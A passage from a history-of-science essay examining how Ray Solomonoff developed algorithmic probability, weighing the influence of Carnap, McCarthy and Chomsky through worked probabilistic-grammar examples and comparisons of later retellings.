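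Solomonoff responded quickly. On 28 December 1956 he sent Herbert Simon, another Dartmouth participant, "a preface and an additional appendix" to his August report. The body of the report does not mention Chomsky, but the preface does. In it Solomonoff wrote that his machine, if trained on grammatical sentences, could probably learn to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by the standard of Chomsky's best approximation to English. He may have known of Chomsky's work before the September symposium, since his widow says only that the two met in the mid-1950s, but the earliest written sign of it is from after the symposium.

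Learning a grammar from correct sentences alone is harder than the preface suggests. No correct sentence, such as aabb, can refute a grammar that permits every string of a's and b's. A method that only discards refuted hypotheses, as the 1956 machine did, lacks the basis that probabilities provide for preferring a stricter grammar.

### Grammars with probabilities

Solomonoff had time to work on this because of Calvin Mooers, who had founded the Zator Company around 1954 to develop information retrieval. Mooers read and liked the Dartmouth report when it circulated at the MIT symposium. According to Grace Solomonoff, he wrote to Solomonoff that he hoped to set up "a program of purely speculative thinking", funded through interest in information retrieval. He won a government contract for it, and Solomonoff joined the company full time in about 1958. Gács and Vitányi describe a staff of Mooers,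 his wife, a secretary and Solomonoff, with occasional visitors such as Minsky.

Solomonoff's papers from these years are mostly about language. In 1958 he spoke at a cybernetics congress on mechanising language learning. A year later he presented *A new method for discovering the grammars of phrase structure languages* at the first congress of the International Federation for Information Processing. He also began to attach probabilities to grammars. Chomsky had kept probability separate from grammar. The lecture notes *Linguistic and Computational Theories of Grammar* quote a 1957 footnote in which he wrote that probabilistic models of the use of language "can be quite rewarding", but distinguished use from syntactic structure.

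In a probabilistic grammar, each rule carries a probability. Give both rules above a probability of 1/2:

S → aSb (1/2)

S → ab (1/2)

Generating the string ab takes only the second rule, so its probability is 1/2. Generating aabb takes the first rule and then the second, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The string aaabbb has a probability of 1/8, and each further pair of letters halves it. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, and a string such as aab has probability zero. In some other grammars, a string can be generated in more than one way, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its different derivations.

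The permissive grammar can also have probabilities, such as 1/4 for each of its four rules, S → aS, S → bS, S → a and S → b. It then gives aabb a probability of (1/4)^4 = 1/256, far less than the strict grammar's 1/4, because it spreads its probability over so many other strings.

A fair comparison must also account for each grammar's complexity, since a grammar that just lists the observed sentences will fit them very well. One way is to count bits. For example, the strict grammar might take 20 bits to write down and the permissive one 12, though the true numbers depend on the notation. Encoding a sentence of probability 2^(−n) then adds n bits. The strict grammar uses one bit for each pair of letters, to specify which rule comes next, while the permissive grammar uses two bits for each letter.

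| Sentences observed | Strict grammar, total bits | Permissive grammar, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 20 + 1 = 21 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| ab, aabb | 20 + 3 = 23 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| ab, aabb, aaabbb | 20 + 6 = 26 | 12 + 24 = 36 |

After one sentence, the permissive grammar is more probable because it is simpler. After three, the total description using the strict grammar is ten bits shorter, so if every bit halves the probability, the strict grammar is 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable. This is Bayes's rule in another form. The strict grammar's 20 bits give its prior probability, 2^(−20), and the 6 bits for the sentences give their probability under that grammar, 2^(−6), for a product of 2^(−26).

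Solomonoff had most of these elements by 1959. That September he gave a conference paper on machine translation and information retrieval. According to its summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he discussed Chomsky's types of language and how to judge the "goodness of fit" of a possible sentence. In a long appendix he gave a formula for the probability that a particular probabilistic language generates a given sequence, and used Bayes's rule to find the best language. He also used a language's prior probability to measure its complexity. In 1960 he did the reverse, deriving the prior probability from the length of a description.

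### From grammars to programs

The bits in the table form a two-part code. For aaabbb, the first 20 bits specify the strict grammar and the last three specify the derivation. The derivation could be written as 001, where 0 stands for the first rule and 1 for the second. A computer programmed with the notation can read all 23 bits and print the string, so the grammar and the derivation together are a program for a special machine that interprets only grammars.

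Such a machine misses some simple regularities. Another of Chomsky's examples is a language of echo sentences, such as abab and aabaab, in which the second half repeats the first. No grammar of the kind above, in which each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of its neighbours, can generate exactly these strings. But a very short program can read some letters and print them twice. If a universal machine replaces the special one, the first part of the code can be any set of instructions, including any grammar.

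Chomsky's *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959) treats a grammar as a device that enumerates sentences. It studies a series of restrictions that lead from Turing machines, through two kinds of phrase structure system, to finite-state devices. Removing these restrictions generalizes phrase structure grammars to arbitrary programs.

This leads to the 1960 report's two proposals, which are to weight a string by its shortest description and to count its other descriptions too. For example, both grammars in the table generate aabb, one in 22 bits and the other in 20, so it is natural to add 2^(−22) and 2^(−20) rather than keep only the larger. Solomonoff issued the report in February 1960 and revised it that November, and it went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject.

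According to the documents, Solomonoff was thinking about Chomsky's grammars by December 1956, was working on how to learn them in 1958 and 1959, and had the universal machine by February 1960. The step in between, in which a program takes the place of a grammar, is a reconstruction. The closest thing to a source for it is Grace Solomonoff, who writes that the probabilistic language "provided the breakthrough he needed" and that he then used the universal Turing machine to put the generator of the patterns into binary form. The memoir's abstract lists Chomsky among the major influences, but the 1960 report cites only Carnap's book.

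Solomonoff could also have reached the same formula by a shorter route, without grammars. He had been thinking about the packing problem for years, and fixing a universal machine solves it. The grammars gave him a worked example in which a hypothesis has a length, generates data with definite probabilities and competes with other hypotheses under Bayes's rule. They plausibly helped him, though he may not have needed them.

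In the second part of his 1964 paper, Solomonoff returned to phrase structure grammars and used his theory to look for the best one for a given set of strings. He called the model "admittedly inadequate" and the results plausible but uncertain. By then he was applying the theory to grammars, so the paper shows that the two fit together but is weak evidence about which idea led to the other.

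## How has the story been retold, and does it match the record?

Later writers agree that Solomonoff was the first to define algorithmic probability, but they disagree about who helped him. His friends and family credit Carnap, McCarthy and Chomsky to varying degrees. An obituary from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, credits only McCarthy. Encyclopedias and writing about AIXI often leave out all three and trace the idea to Occam's razor, Epicurus, Bayes and Turing. AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses universal induction to predict the results of its possible actions and picks the best one.

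### Who gets the credit

| Account | Carnap | McCarthy | Chomsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitányi, obituary | His theory had shortcomings to overcome | His idea "got stuck" | His talk revived Solomonoff's interest in formal machines |
| Gács and Vitányi | Possible inspiration | His idea "got stuck" | Solomonoff's 1957 paper partly used his work |
| Grace Solomonoff, Dartmouth history | Professor | Significant influence | No role |
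| Grace Solomonoff, biography | Left a problem to solve | Introduced him to Turing machines | His grammars were the basis of the solution |
| Foresight Institute | No role | Inspiration | No role |
| Vitányi, introduction for SFI Press | In the bibliography | Not in the bibliography | Not in the bibliography |
| Rathmanner and Hutter | Appears only in a rival's model | No role | No role |

The first two accounts share many sentences, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ mainly in how much they claim. The obituary says that Chomsky's talk "started Solomonoff thinking anew about formal machines in induction". The joint article omits this claim and says only that Carnap "may indeed have provided the inspiration" for a probability based on pure logic.

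Grace Solomonoff emphasises a different person in each of her two works. In her history of Dartmouth, she gives McCarthy a large part, although he disliked probabilistic methods. In her July 2026 biography, she leaves out McCarthy's story of the computer in the old house and says that her husband saw in Chomsky's grammars "a basis for solving Carnap's problem". McCarthy and Chomsky could both have helped, and a history of one summer naturally concentrates on the people who were there.

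The biography is the only one of these accounts to connect Carnap directly with Chomsky. The connection makes sense because Carnap had to choose a language before his theory could assign probabilities, whereas someone with a class of probabilistic grammars can use the data to choose among them. But Grace Solomonoff cites no note or letter in which her husband made the connection, so it may be her own interpretation.

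The Foresight Institute obituary extends McCarthy's story to a very big house containing every possible computer. We number the computers, check each one against our sequence, and take the first that prints it. The obituary says Solomonoff discovered this "with an inspiration from John McCarthy", which is fair, but the procedure is not algorithmic probability. It keeps a single program, whereas Solomonoff's formula adds up the weights of all of them. When the weights are left out, there is little reason to mention Carnap.

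Vitányi's introduction for SFI Press, the Santa Fe Institute's publisher, starts from statistics. It presents algorithmic probability as a partial answer to the problem of finding a valid prior for Bayes's rule, a problem that can be explained without mentioning Carnap or Chomsky.

### Occam and Epicurus

Rathmanner and Hutter give a long version of the other ancestry. In their treatise, they set out to examine "the major historical contributions that have led to the formulation of Solomonoff Induction". Their history chapter begins with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that if several theories fit the data, we should keep them all. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham advised the opposite, keeping only the simplest. Later in the chapter, the universal machine comes from Turing and the measure of simplicity comes from Kolmogorov.

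In their treatise, Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the conflict between Epicurus's principle and Occam's razor with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. A strict follower of Epicurus would have to take both possibilities equally seriously, which would make the watch useless. Rathmanner and Hutter resolve the conflict by giving each computable hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The hypothesis that the watch is slow keeps some weight, but less than the hypothesis that it is accurate, because its description has to include the fault.

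They also show how a preference for simplicity can come out of Epicurus's even-handedness. Suppose all 32 five-bit programs are equally probable. If three particular bits at the start are enough to produce the data, the last two can be anything, so four of the 32 programs qualify, with a combined probability of 4/32, or 2^(−3). If the data need four particular bits, only two programs qualify, with a combined probability of 2/32, or 2^(−4). The shorter description gets twice the weight, even though all the programs started out equally probable.

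This argument supports the formula well but is poor evidence of where Solomonoff got it. Kolmogorov cannot have supplied the measure of simplicity, since he published it in 1965, five years after Solomonoff's report. According to Vitányi, Solomonoff came to complexity as a "side product" of his prior, whereas the treatise puts complexity first.

Occam and Epicurus are harder to rule out as influences. The 1960 report favours sequences with a short description and also counts their other descriptions, so both principles are recognisable in it. But Gács and Vitányi point out that the report combines simplicity with Bayesian statistics without referring explicitly to either tradition. Grace Solomonoff calls the first idea "related to" Occam's razor and the second "similar to" Epicurus's principle, without claiming that her husband had read about either. Her sample of his college reading includes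 Carnap, Bertrand Russell, Hans Reichenbach, Kolmogorov and a good deal of science fiction, but not Epicurus.

Solomonoff must have known Occam's razor in some form, as every scientist does, so it can't explain much about why he found the formula and others did not. The ideas of Bayes and Turing are part of the formula's logic, and they also more plausibly helped lead him to it. Solomonoff was using Bayes's rule to choose between languages in 1959, and he described in his memoir how Turing machines had contributed to his understanding of logic.

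The treatise's reference list has nothing by Carnap or Chomsky and omits the 1997 memoir, but Carnap's work appears indirectly in a section criticizing a theory of confirmation that the philosopher Patrick Maher published in 2004. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a population of a million ravens, of which we have seen 1,000, all black. Maher's formula gives the hypothesis that all million are black a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, which they rightly find absurd. With the settings they use, this formula is Carnap's measure m*, so the treatise presents the theory Solomonoff started from only as a flaw in a competing account.

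The omission suits the purpose of the treatise. Rathmanner and Hutter want to show that universal induction follows, "in a very loose sense", from rationality itself, and they argue that adding decision theory to the best possible predictor gives the best possible agent, AIXI. Their argument rests on principles, so they have no need to discuss Solomonoff's teachers. But encyclopedia articles turn the list of principles into a list of Solomonoff's inspirations. That is a claim about his life, and there seems to be no evidence that Epicurus inspired him.

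### What happened in 1956 and 1957

According to Vitányi's obituary, Solomonoff presented "An Inductive Inference Machine" at the MIT symposium in September 1956, where Chomsky also spoke. Gács and Vitányi later wrote that Solomonoff circulated the manuscript at Dartmouth and presented a paper of the same name at a convention in 1957.

According to Grace Solomonoff, whose account is probably right, McCarthy had wanted several of the Dartmouth reports, including this one, on the symposium programme but missed a deadline. He gave a summary of the summer's work, and Ray Solomonoff circulated copies of his paper. Neither appeared in the proceedings. Her account is the most detailed and fits the later article by Gács and Vitányi, so "circulated" is very likely the right word.

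Solomonoff had finished his report by 14 August, so Chomsky's talk in September cannot have shaped it. Gács and Vitányi say that the paper partly used Chomsky's work, but this can be true only of the 1957 version.

Both obituaries say that McCarthy's idea "got stuck" at Dartmouth. That is true of the group, but Solomonoff was more hopeful in his own note of that July, and in the memoir his widow quotes him: "I remembered the idea because it seemed intuitively reasonable." None of the retellings cites a document from the next three years in which he used the idea. It is plausible that he carried it forward, but for those years the claim depends on his memory.

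The earliest known statement of algorithmic probability dates from February 1960, though accounts that dwell on McCarthy can give the impression that the theory dates from Dartmouth. Even Grace Solomonoff finds only "glimmers" of it in her husband's writings of 1956, such as the concept of using different methods to solve the same problem. She dates the first known publication to February 1960. Both obituaries give November 1960, when the revised report came out, and Rathmanner and Hutter begin with the 1964 journal paper.

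History of Information's *Solomonoff Publishes the First Paper on Machine Learning* makes a larger, incorrect claim about the 1957 paper. Turing had discussed learning machines in print in 1950. The proceedings of the 1956 symposium omitted Solomonoff's paper but included one by Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues on simulating the psychologist Donald Hebb's cell assemblies, groups of neurons that form through learning. Others at Dartmouth were working on learning too. Minsky had been trying to make neural networks learn since the early 1950s, and Solomonoff himself noted that Arthur Samuel, who had written a program to play checkers, was "entirely interested in the learning problem".

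Some writers narrow the claim to probabilistic machine learning, which is easier to defend, but the simplified machine in the 1956 report hardly used probabilities. Gács and Vitányi say only that Solomonoff "treated questions of machine learning early on", and the evidence supports that.

### What citations can show

Gács and Vitányi say that Solomonoff's 1960 report cites only Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*. A listing of the 1964 paper's references includes Carnap, Turing, McCarthy and Chomsky. These citations could give the impression that Carnap inspired the theory and that the other three came in later.

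The 1960 report shows why it is unsafe to infer that a work had no influence on Solomonoff because he did not cite it. By the third paragraph of the introduction, he is treating a description as a program for a general-purpose computer, yet he does not cite Turing, whose machine is essential to the theory. He also uses Bayesian reasoning without citing a source. The document was a technical report from a tiny company, and Gács and Vitányi describe it as informal and groping.

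A citation shows that an author knew a work by a certain date and thought it worth mentioning, but not when he first read it or whether it gave him the idea. Solomonoff, for example, mentioned Chomsky in December 1956, left him out in 1960 and cited him again in 1964. The second part of the 1964 paper applies the theory to phrase structure grammars, so Solomonoff would have cited Chomsky there even if grammars had played no part in the discovery.

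The 1964 citation of McCarthy is a little more useful, because it shows that Solomonoff was connecting McCarthy's work with his own theory 33 years before he published the story of the old house in his memoir. But it doesn't establish that the conversation took place as he remembered it.

Carnap's book is the only one named in the 1960 report, which makes the citation stronger evidence of influence than most. Since Solomonoff named that book and left out even Turing, he probably saw his work as an answer to it. This fits with the notes Carnap made about Solomonoff's ideas in 1951. It also fits with both obituaries, according to which Solomonoff wanted a general theory of induction without the shortcomings of Carnap's.

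### Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Levin

Kolmogorov reached the same measure of complexity from a different problem. A fair coin is equally likely to produce any two sequences of the same length, so ordinary probability theory can't explain why one looks random and another doesn't. One can solve this by calling a sequence random if no program much shorter than the sequence will print it. According to Vitányi, Kolmogorov's motives were randomness and information theory, while Solomonoff's was inductive reasoning.

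Gács and Vitányi write that Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow at about the time Minsky drew attention to Solomonoff's findings in a report of April 1961. Kolmogorov himself said that he "came to similar conclusions" in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. Solomonoff was first by either account. His publications seem to have received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, and by then the measure was coming to be called Kolmogorov complexity.

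Gregory Chaitin, an American mathematician, was the third inventor. Gács and Vitányi say that he properly defined the same complexity at the end of one of his papers, and Grace Solomonoff places his version later in the 1960s. Chaitin has described the field as a mixture of Shannon's information theory and Turing's theory of computability, a description that includes neither Carnap nor Chomsky.

Neither Carnap nor Chomsky was needed for the idea of shortest descriptions or for the invariance theorem, but the same can't be said of the universal prior. Grace Solomonoff divides her husband's theory into four ideas: simplicity, keeping several explanations, using the result as a Bayesian prior, and independence from the choice of machine. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper had the first and the last. Vitányi writes that Solomonoff had the universal prior several years before anybody else.

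Levin's work of around 1970 is the closest thing to a second discovery of the prior. Gács and Vitányi say that Levin introduced his version of M as a natural framework for studying complexity and randomness, not in response to Solomonoff. But his work may not have been fully independent, because Kolmogorov had told him about Solomonoff's work, and Levin added a reference to it.

Still, the step from complexity to the prior is short. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi give the relation

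Km(x) − 2 log Km(x) ≤ −log M(x) ≤ Km(x),

with logarithms to base 2. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, then M(x) lies between 2^(−1000) and about 2^(−980). Someone who had Kolmogorov complexity and wanted to assign probabilities could have started with 2^(−Km(x)) and been fairly close on this scale. It seems likely that somebody would have found the universal prior by the 1970s even if Solomonoff had never met Carnap.

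Carnap's influence helps explain why Solomonoff developed his theory in 1960 and why it took the form it did. Solomonoff used short descriptions to assign probabilities before any data arrive, the task Carnap had set himself, whereas Kolmogorov used them to define randomness.

Chomsky's influence is harder to identify in the theory. The best candidate is the sum over different descriptions of the same string. A probabilistic grammar adds up different derivations of a sentence in the same way, and Kolmogorov's 1965 paper has no such sum. But Grace Solomonoff says that her husband's Dartmouth report, which he wrote before Chomsky's talk, already contained the idea of explaining one pattern in different ways to predict what comes next. Chomsky's grammars may have helped Solomonoff make this idea precise and saved him some time, but he could probably have reached the formula without them.
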